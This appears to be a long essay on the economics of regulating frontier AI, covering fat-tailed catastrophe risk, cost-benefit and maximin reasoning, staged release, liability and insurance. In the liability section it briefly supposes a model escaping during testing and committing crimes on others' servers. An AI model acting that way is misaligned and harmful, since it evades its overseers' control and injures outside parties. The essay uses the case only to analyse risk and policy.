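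Congress could not easily have written a precise technical threshold in advance, because the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a method that scores how much ability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it. A law could more easily set a procedure, which might require the government to give the company written reasons for an order within days, treat models with similar abilities alike, let a court review the order, and renew or drop it after two weeks. Those requirements would hardly have slowed an emergency order on 12 June.

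### Choosing between disorder and abuse

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) gives economists a way to compare the damage from unchecked firms with the damage from unchecked officials. It uses "disorder" for harm that private parties do to each other, such as theft, fraud, careless accidents and bribing a judge. It uses "dictatorship" for harm that the state and its officials do, such as seizing property or refusing a licence in order to protect a friend.

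On a graph with losses from state abuse along the bottom and losses from private disorder up the side, the possible institutions form a curve that slopes down from left to right, because giving the state more power reduces disorder but increases abuse. Reputation and private agreements are at the top left, followed by lawsuits, then regulation, then state ownership at the bottom right. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the first increases in state power prevent a lot of disorder and later ones prevent little. The best choice is the point on the curve with the smallest total loss.

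The invented figures below show how that point can move. In each cell, the first number is the loss from disorder and the second is the loss from state abuse.

| Institution | Capable state, ordinary firms | Capable state, powerful firms | Weak state, powerful firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and private agreements | 90 + 5 = 95 | 110 + 5 = 115 | **110 + 5 = 115** |
| Lawsuits | **40 + 10 = 50** | 80 + 10 = 90 | 95 + 25 = 120 |
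| Regulation | 25 + 30 = 55 | **35 + 30 = 65** | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| State ownership | 15 + 70 = 85 | 20 + 70 = 90 | 60 + 120 = 180 |

When firms are powerful enough to outspend their victims in court, regulation becomes the best choice. If the state is also weak, its officials stop little harm and abuse their powers more, so adding a regulator makes things worse. This is also why a country can copy another's institutions and get poor results, which the paper examines in former colonies.

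Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer developed the point about powerful firms in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), which asks why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation in the early twentieth century. They argue that people will try to subvert any system of enforcement, by bribery, threats or expensive lawyers, so a society should consider how easily each system can be subverted.

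Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by skipping a precaution, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. A court can deter this only by charging more than $100 million after an accident. An inspector who sees every omission can deter it with a fine only slightly above $1 million. If subverting either one costs $20 million, the firm will subvert the court but not the inspector. If it costs $200 million, the firm will subvert neither, so the court would be enough and society could save the expense of inspectors. If it costs $100,000, the firm will subvert both, and doing nothing might be cheaper than paying for ineffective inspections.

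This makes regular inspections with moderate fines look more robust than a single decision worth billions of dollars. Blocking a leading AI model is a decision of that size, so companies and politicians have a strong motive to influence whoever can make it. A regulator may still need the power to block a model to stop an imminent disaster, in which case its use of that power needs unusually close supervision.

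Nobody has measured either loss for frontier AI, so the framework cannot be used to place the United States on the curve. A government may also be capable in one field and weak in another. The leading developers are rich and know more than officials, which favours regulation over relying on lawsuits. But CAISI is small, and the June episode showed how few limits there were on the executive, so broad discretion looks risky for now. Written reasons, court review and more expert staff would reduce abuse without leaving firms freer to do harm, which would move the whole curve towards lower losses. Congress could grant narrow powers first and widen them after seeing how officials used them.

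## What rare and severe harms do to the weighing of costs and benefits

A clumsy or partly captured regulator may still be worth having if the harm it reduces is large enough. The benefit of a rule is the probability of the harm, multiplied by its severity and by the share of the intended effect that the regulator delivers. For the worst AI harms, nobody can measure the probability. Economists who studied climate change faced the same difficulty. Their best-known theorem about it shows why leaving unlikely disasters out of the calculation is a mistake, though it does not prove that safety justifies unlimited sacrifice.

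### Two risks with the same average

Suppose one industry has a 10% chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion, and another has a 0.01% chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. Both lose $1 billion a year on average. A safety rule that costs $0.8 billion a year and halves either probability would save only $0.5 billion a year on average, so it fails a simple cost-benefit test in both industries.

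The first industry's regulator will see an accident about once a decade and can soon check the estimate. The second regulator can't. Fifty years without a disaster would be 99.5% likely if the true probability were 0.01% a year, and still 95% likely if it were 0.1%. Suppose experts therefore allow a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 0.1%. The expected yearly loss becomes

0.9 × $1 billion + 0.1 × $10 billion = $1.9 billion.

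The rule now saves $0.95 billion a year and passes.

Doubt about a tiny probability often raises the average, because an estimate of 0.01% can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points but too low by far more. But if the experts thought 0.005% and 0.015% equally likely, the average would still be 0.01% and the rule would still fail.

If capture or mismanagement leaves only 60% of the rule's effect, the saving falls to $0.57 billion and the rule again costs more than it saves. With the same weak regulator, the rule would be worth its cost if the disaster cost $15 trillion instead of $10 trillion. When a regulator is half as effective, the harm must be twice as severe, or twice as likely, to justify the same expense.

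These sums treat one loss of $10 trillion as if it were a thousand losses of $10 billion. Most people would find the single loss worse, because each further dollar matters more to a country that has already lost a lot. Economists often describe this with the utility function

U = C^(1−η) / (1−η),

where C is consumption and η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is higher for people who mind large losses more. If a country consumes $30 trillion a year and η is 2, losing $10 trillion in one year is as bad as losing $15 trillion in small amounts. That is enough to reverse the verdict once more.

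| Assumptions about the $10 trillion disaster | Yearly benefit of the rule | Worth $0.8 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability is 0.01%, rule has its full effect | $0.50 billion | No |
| One-in-ten chance that it is 0.1%, full effect | $0.95 billion | Yes |
| Same doubt, 60% of the effect | $0.57 billion | No |
| Same doubt, 60% of the effect, η = 2 | $0.86 billion | Yes |

Bank regulators make a similar calculation when they set how much capital banks must hold against a rare crisis, though they can learn from past crises.

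Very unlikely outcomes can be worth counting, even though ignoring them would simplify the analysis. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" when its probability is below 5%, and that most of the risks people insure against, such as dying in a given year, are in that range.

### Weitzman's theorem

In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls so slowly as outcomes become more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average occurs 0.13% of the time, as Conte and Kelly (2021) note. Under one common fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it occurs about 0.7% of the time. For an outcome more than ten standard deviations above the average, the probability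 is about one in 10²³ under the normal distribution and about one in 5,000 under the fat-tailed one.

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how ordinary ignorance can produce such a tail. His "dismal theorem" has four steps.

1. Set today's consumption at 1, and let C be consumption in the distant future and Y its logarithm. An extra unit of future consumption is worth most if people turn out to be poor. Its value today is proportional to the average of C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY).
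2. Suppose Y follows a bell curve with a known mean m and a known standard deviation s. The average is then e^(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite.
3. In reality nobody knows s. Scientists estimate it from n observations and some prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman calls k. Averaging over all the values that s might have turns the bell curve into a Student's t curve with n + k degrees of freedom, which has fat tails.
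4. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, but the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. The product grows without limit, so the average is infinite however many observations there are.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the risk even slightly. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by assuming a minimum level of consumption at which civilisation survives, which makes the amount society should pay finite. He linked that minimum to a number, λ, which measures how much people would pay to reduce the risk of total catastrophe. It is analogous to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. For an individual's death, λ is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption.

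With η = 2, the share of consumption w that people would give up to remove a probability p of catastrophe satisfies

1/(1−w) = 1 + pλ.

If λ is 100, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If λ is 1,000, which Weitzman thought might suit a whole civilisation better, they would give up 83%. The result depends on λ more than on almost anything else, but nobody knows how to measure λ for a civilisation.

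Weitzman called this a "generalized precautionary principle", but he wondered whether applying it too literally would stop all progress. He recommended judging case by case how much people know about the extremes. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which made him less worried about genetically modified crops. There was no comparable experience with rapid warming.

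Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, though he found climate change more worrying than any of them. By his criterion, advanced AI resembles climate change more than asteroids, because there is no record of earlier cases. But his dismal theorem applies only where losses have no natural limit, so it doesn't cover a cyberattack that could damage a few hospitals, even though such an attack could be very serious.

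### What Nordhaus and Pindyck disputed

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His fuller reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), begins with the example of a city that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. The city then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years, and so on. Normally the safe distance eventually stops growing. Under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, and the city would never find a best policy.

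For that to happen, the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept some tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

For the expected loss to be infinite, the tail must also be fat enough relative to people's risk aversion (η). Nordhaus studied output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He fitted a curve to the largest declines, using an index that is lower when the tail is fatter. The expected loss is infinite only if η is greater than one plus this index. With an index of 3, η would have to exceed 4, which Nordhaus considers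 higher than people's observed behaviour suggests.

This evidence is less reassuring than it first appears. Nordhaus's estimates of the index ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and at the low end η would only need to exceed 3.3. Also, the countries in his data could trade with others and receive aid while they recovered. No such record could include a disaster that struck every country at once and left none able to help.

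Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the theorem leaves out the effects of policy. It covers only how bad the future might be, but the benefit of a rule depends on how much of that harm the rule would prevent. If no available policy can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much people fear them.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) showed that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compared two distributions for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of at least 10°C is 4.1% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.67% under the thin-tailed one.

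In Pindyck's model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would have been. He assumes that beyond some level of warming, an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable. The table shows the average value of an extra unit, calculated from his formulas with η = 2. Without warming, this value would be 1. A higher value justifies spending more to limit warming.

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
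|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| It never stops | 13.0 | Infinite |

The thin-tailed distribution has the higher figure in the first row because it puts more probability on moderate warming, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C compared with 23% under the fat-tailed distribution. So the shape of the tail alone does not determine which figure is higher. An AI regulator who thinks only about extinction could likewise neglect accidents that are less severe but much more likely.

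Pindyck thinks that if a near-existential threat is not wholly improbable and people can reduce it, they should, and that they don't need a theorem about fat tails to see why. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he cared more about the basic ideas than the technical details. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. By then he and Weitzman disagreed mainly about how often the extreme case arises.

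### Twelve catastrophes and one budget

Other things besides AI might cause a global disaster. Pindyck imagines 12 catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and a highly contagious virus, and supposes that people would pay 10% of national income to avoid any one of them. They cannot pay 120% to avoid all 12, so the amount they would pay to avoid each one must fall once they consider the others.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck turned this into a rule in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They assume that the catastrophes are independent and that avoiding each one costs a fixed share of consumption for ever. Let w be the share that people would pay to avoid one catastrophe if it were the only one they could avoid, and τ the share that avoiding it really costs. With η = 2, society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

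(1 + sum of w/(1−w)) / (product of 1/(1−τ)).

The benefits in the top line add up, but the costs in the bottom line multiply, because each new project takes its share from people already made poorer by the earlier ones. Each project therefore hurts more than the one before.

Suppose that w is 10% and τ is 8% for all 12 catastrophes. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the formula gives 1 for doing nothing, 1.022 for avoiding one catastrophe, 1.038 for avoiding three and 1.035 for avoiding four. Society should therefore avoid three and accept the risk of the other nine. Trying to avoid all 12 would bring the figure down to 0.86, leaving society worse off than avoiding none.

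This matters only for projects that take a noticeable share of national income. The $0.8 billion rule costs less than 0.003% of a $30 trillion economy, so officials can safely judge it on its own. A plan to halt AI development for many years might cost several per cent, and its supporters would then have to compare it with what the same sacrifice could do against pandemics or nuclear war.

### Precaution and the worst case

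Under the precautionary principle, governments act against serious threats before scientists agree on how likely they are. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The worked example fits this version well, because doubt about the probability made the rule worth adopting. Stronger versions forbid a new technology until its supporters prove it is safe.

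The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations in the Obama White House, objects that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option when regulation brings risks of its own. Suppose the rule in the example also slows vaccine development and so raises the yearly chance of an equally costly pandemic by 0.004 percentage points. A strict follower of the principle could then accept neither the rule nor AI without it. Comparing expected losses favors rejecting the rule, because its benefit falls from $0.95 billion to $0.55 billion a year, which is less than it costs.

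The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible rule for regulation in general, but he defends it in some narrower cases, above all when the worst outcome is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities to it. Even then, he sees a problem with using it if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

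Maximin gives strange results in the worked example, where the rule only halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss. The worst outcome is the same with or without the rule, so strict maximin gives no reason to adopt it and would support only a complete ban. But suppose the banned technology would have saved 1,000 lives a year. At $10 million per life, the ban would give up benefits worth $10 billion a year to remove an expected loss of $1.9 billion. Maximin still favours the ban, because $10 trillion is the bigger loss. Sunstein's narrower rule does not, because the ban gives up a large benefit and experts have at least a rough idea of the probability of the loss.

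If a ban could also lead to a $10 trillion pandemic, the worst outcomes with and without the ban would be equal, and maximin would give no guidance. Sunstein adds that some technologies offer a small chance of extraordinary gains, which he calls miracles. Someone who gives special weight to unlikely disasters needs a reason to ignore these gains.

The narrower rule works best for precautions that have only minor drawbacks and guard against dangers nobody can quantify. A three-month delay to test a new AI model might qualify, unless the model would save many lives. In that case even a short delay would lead to more deaths, as it does with life-saving medicines.

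### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between AI's economic benefits and its risks. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones asks how long society should keep using it.

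Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so society should continue using AI as long as v is less than g/δ, which is 10 here. At today's incomes, v is about 6. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion.

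| Risk aversion (η) | Years of AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists regard both 1 and 2 as reasonable values of η, but raising it from 1 to 2 turns a reckless society into a fairly cautious one. Any single "acceptable" risk quoted from such a model therefore depends largely on the choice of η.

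Medical progress makes people in the model more willing to take risks, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose that AI would halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of their remaining life is the value of one year divided by the sum of the two rates, so it rises from 50 years' worth to about 67. They would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, since 75% of 67 is about 50. Jones's fuller model gives results of roughly this size even when η is 2 or 3.

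That calculation compares using AI now with never using it, but a government can also wait. In the same example, about 0.5% of the population would die during a year's delay who would have survived with the new medicine. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research would lower the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. So even when the medical benefits are large enough to justify a large gamble, a short delay can be justified first, but only if people learn how to lower the risk during it.

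In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. The result depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

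One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, nearly 400 times the cost of the rule in the worked example. The two cases differ so much because the losses differ in severity. At $10 million a life, a loss of $10 trillion is equivalent to one million deaths. The deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion, and a 0.01% yearly chance of that is an expected loss of $340 billion a year. Halving that chance for $0.8 billion a year would be worth more than it cost even if the regulator achieved only 1% of the intended reduction.

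The same multiplication applies to rules that increase risk. If a rule slightly raised the risk of extinction, for example by moving development to less careful companies, the expected harm would be just as large. When the stakes are this high, the cost of a rule matters less than evidence about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

### Learning before a wide release

Learning can be worth a lot even when it prevents no harm directly. In the worked example with the fully effective rule, suppose a test could show whether the yearly probability is 0.01% or 0.1%. Without the test, the government adopts the rule and gains an average of $0.15 billion a year after costs. With the test, the government drops the rule nine times out of ten and keeps it in the tenth case, where it prevents an average of $5 billion in harm a year at a cost of $0.8 billion. The average gain rises to $0.42 billion a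 year, so the test is worth $0.27 billion a year. The test is worth almost nothing if the result arrives after an irreversible release.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity growth in many sectors but might turn out to be disastrous. A sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how quickly it adopts the technology. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually speeding up as years pass without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose before people know whether the technology is safe.

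Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about the technology by using it. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), his result is that this learning can justify faster adoption, as long as society can reverse it. The disagreement between the two models is about facts. Waiting is useful if safety researchers can discover an AI system's dangers in the laboratory, but people learn little from a long wait if the dangers appear only when the system is used.

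Guerreiro and colleagues' model, which had not been peer reviewed as of its May 2026 version, has one developer, N households and two periods. In simplified form, each user gains a benefit u but imposes an expected harm h on every household, so society should allow a full release only if u is at least N × h. An unregulated developer gives little or no weight to the harm to others, and it also expects h to be lower than society does.

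Making the developer pay for the damage afterwards works if everyone agrees on h. Suppose u is 50, N is 100 and society expects h to be 1, so each user does 100 of harm for a benefit of 50. If the developer believes h is 0.2, it expects to pay 20 for each user, so it releases the product. The regulator could correct for this with a tax if it knew the developer's beliefs, but a developer would pretend to be pessimistic if that lowered its tax. A cap on how much a company can be made to pay makes damages even less effective.

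The best policy in the model does not require knowing anyone's beliefs. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release. If it is high, the regulator limits the first release to a small group of users, looks at the results, and either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. This test should be larger when its information is worth more relative to the harm it might do. In one version of the model, a regulator who sees a benefit-to-cost ratio half the developer's would allow a test only a quarter as large.

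Guerreiro and colleagues note that companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected partners to learn about the risks first. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, though, an unregulated developer usually tests on too many people and later releases some products that it should withdraw.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy is best only if those beliefs are sound. A regulator who is far too pessimistic would carry out a mistaken policy just as efficiently. The regulator in the model also wants only to serve the public. The paper mentions regulatory capture and high compliance costs as real dangers but leaves them out of the calculation. These problems reduced the rule's effect to 60% in the worked example.

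Testing has value in the model only because the regulator can still withdraw the product. If the first release is irreversible, the regulator has no later decision that test results could inform, so the best policy is to allow the release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and otherwise forbid it. This fits publishing an AI model's weights, though a company can first learn about the risks by running the AI model on its own servers.

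### Whose probability should count

Experts disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton left Google to speak freely about threats to humanity, while LeCun and Sutton have called such fears overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that large insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, which suggests that the insurers do not trust any estimate of the risk enough to set a price.

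In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) debated such risks for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These are about 0.04% and 0.005% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released, so the numbers are better evidence of how far informed people can differ than of the risk today.

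Disagreement about the probability of extinction affects whether to support a rule only when the two sides' estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If extinction counts as a loss of $3,400 trillion, a rule that halves the risk for $0.8 billion a year is worthwhile if the yearly probability of extinction is above about 0.00005%, so the experts and the superforecasters should both support it. A programme that achieves the same reduction for $300 billion a year breaks even at about 0.018%, which lies between the two groups' estimates, so the experts should support it and the superforecasters should oppose it. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can therefore still agree on cheap rules that reduce it.

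Combining the estimates is difficult. Weitzman took 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and averaged their upper limits. After allowing for further releases of greenhouse gases, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming. Nordhaus objected that averaging upper limits exaggerates the tail when the studies use different data. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits puts the combined limit about 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, while pooling all the data puts it at 0.02.

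Nordhaus's correction helps less with AI because experts' forecasts are not independent samples. Many of the experts have read the same arguments, so collecting more of their opinions will not reveal an error they share. A regulator would learn more by asking each side what observation would change its mind and then requiring the tests that could produce it.

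## Whether regulators can handle harms they rarely see

The argument for regulating frontier developers before a catastrophe happens rests on four claims:

1. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that caused it.
2. The prospect of paying damages would not make the company careful enough.
3. A regulator can make the harm less likely.
4. The reduction in risk is worth what the regulation costs.

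The claims about companies are well supported for the largest harms, but it is much less certain that a regulator can lower the risk. A government gains little from preventing a disaster that would probably not have happened during its term, and for years nobody can tell from the record whether its rules are working.

### Who would bear the harm

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives two reasons why AI companies invest too little in safety. They are under pressure to build better systems than their competitors, and they are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to society.

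*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a coding agent crashes a customer's platform, other customers may switch to a competitor, so the developer loses money even if nobody sues. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's servers, the victims are not customers and cannot switch to a competitor.

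A catastrophe would hurt the developer too. It could turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power, but each company considers only its own share of that loss. Executives who would die in a global disaster have a personal reason to be careful, but they also stand to gain far more than most people if the gamble succeeds, so they might accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse.

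### What liability can deter

The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit affect a company's choices. As with the chemical plant, society wants to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. The company minimises

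x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller),

where h is the harm, y is what the company owns and q is the probability that victims sue.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion of harm. If it spends $1 billion a year on precautions, the probability of that harm is 0.01% a year, and doubling the spending halves the probability.

| | Yearly spending on precautions | Yearly probability of disaster | Spending plus expected harm |
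|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $1.00 billion | 0.010% | $2.00 billion |
| Liability, victims certain to sue | $0.32 billion | 0.032% | $3.48 billion |
| Liability, even chance of a lawsuit | $0.22 billion | 0.045% | $4.70 billion |
| Rule demanding half the best amount | $0.50 billion | 0.020% | $2.50 billion |
| Rule demanding twice the best amount | $2.00 billion | 0.005% | $2.50 billion |

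Under liability alone, the company spends at most a third of what it should. It would spend no more if the harm were $100 trillion, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A regulator could demand anything from about a third to about three times the best amount and still do better than liability. That assumes the company spends the money on precautions that work, and it leaves out the benefits lost by delaying useful products.

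The company could pay much less than $1 trillion. Its market value consists mostly of investors' hopes for future profits, and those hopes would collapse after such a disaster. Lawsuits would also be uncertain. Shavell notes that victims of health and environmental harm may not sue, because the harm can be hard to trace or widely dispersed. Victims of an epidemic would have to show that someone had made the virus and that a particular AI model had helped.

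The best argument for liability is that developers understand their own models better than officials do. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell companies apart sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. But officials may know things that developers don't, for example from intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons. A developer that underestimates such a danger will spend even less than the table suggests.

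Relying on courts also costs less than inspection, because inspectors work every year and courts act only after an accident. But there are so few frontier developers to inspect that the saving is small compared with the losses in the table.

Liability alone can be enough for smaller harms. A $1 trillion company can pay for a $10 billion accident in full, and if victims are certain to sue, liability alone works best in Shavell's model. When liability is weaker but still has some force, it is best to combine it with regulation, and the rules can be less strict than they would need to be without lawsuits. Congress could therefore leave most AI accidents to the courts and write rules for the few harms that no company could pay for.

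An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also concludes that only regulation imposed in advance works against the largest harms. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the article argues that this privilege is justified only if victims have some other protection. It calls for federal licences and for making executives personally liable under civil and criminal law. The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay the damages, but prosecutors would still have to prove whose decision caused the disaster.

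### Making developers buy insurance

Congress could also strengthen liability by requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. An insurer charges riskier clients more, so a developer would pay for the risk every year and could lower its premium by taking more care. The insurer might also inspect the developer, set safety conditions or fund research. However, an insured company has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect.

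Although Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the matter, he thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve very little. If many companies each had to buy about $100 million of general cover, the largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Insurers would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

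Trout would apply the requirement only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that was not a captive. After talking to insurers, he expects that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6–10% of that amount each year, and that almost no insurer would offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk. A single specialised insurer could not wait for accident data, and no rival could profit from its safety research.

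These sums are too small for the worst cases. Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. If the company in the table spends $0.32 billion a year, an insurer with $20 billion at stake would expect to lose about $6 million a year to the disaster, while society would expect to lose more than $3 billion. The insurer would still have good reason to guard against smaller, more likely catastrophes. Trout argues that doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

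The largest companies could pay $20 billion in damages without going bankrupt, so insurance would do little to increase their fear of liability. Anthropic's value has passed $1 trillion, up from about $60 billion in 2025, when Trout thought damages of that size could ruin it. He expects insurance to help more in other ways, such as by correcting start-up founders' overconfidence and paying for safety research that benefits every developer.

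An insurer can also save money by reducing its client's liability without reducing the harm, for instance by hiring lawyers who hide damning information. Trout considers this the most serious way the idea could fail. He prefers strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

For disasters that private insurance cannot cover, Trout suggests that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. That would work like a tax on dangerous activity, but officials would have to estimate the risk themselves.

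### Whether governments would make things worse

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI companies have poor incentives but doubts that governments can improve them. Most of the damage from a global catastrophe would occur outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders had left office. But governments gain from military AI and from protecting organised groups such as copyright holders.

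This is a version of Stigler's public-choice argument about industries, in which small organised groups defeat large dispersed ones. Few groups are more dispersed than the possible victims of a future catastrophe, many of whom are foreign or not yet born. Even domestic voters may never find out that a leader neglected the danger. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a president who ignores the risk has a 99.6% chance of completing a four-year term before it happens.

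Tabarrok's historical examples are nuclear technology and American environmental law. Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, yet they raced to build weapons while civilian nuclear power stagnated. The environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, a powerful law whose procedures now hold back clean energy. According to Tabarrok, the law has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms.

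One of his replies to critics is that firms plan further ahead than politicians. A retiring farmer, for example, looks after the soil because exhausted land would sell for less. But the farm's price doesn't reflect damage to a neighbour's soil, and AI regulation is mainly about harm to third parties.

David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a government can restrict private developers whether or not it funds military AI. Rules that slow commercial research would probably also slow the military projects that depend on it. The commenter tlevin wrote that a few regulatory failures prove little unless someone compares them with successes, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging CFCs.

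Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that AI rules will come anyway, and that if careful advocates stay out, the rules will lack their best ideas. Tabarrok called this a fair point but warned that politicians can use fear of AI to justify other policies. At a Senate hearing in 2023, for example, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning about humanity's survival and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs.

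Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, accepted that regulation often goes wrong but argued that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be more dangerous. Richard Ngo objected that the strict controls favoured by people who consider disaster very likely might lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. Kokotajlo answered by comparing regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison is less persuasive to people who think disaster is unlikely even without regulation. Kokotajlo also worries about regulatory capture, and favours specific rules, starting with public reports on what companies' internal systems can do.

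In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) is puzzled that writers who want targeted rules against AI disasters so often oppose actual bills. These writers may have good reasons in a particular case, since a small change in wording can determine whether a rule helps. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that anyone proposing a rule should look for ways it could backfire.

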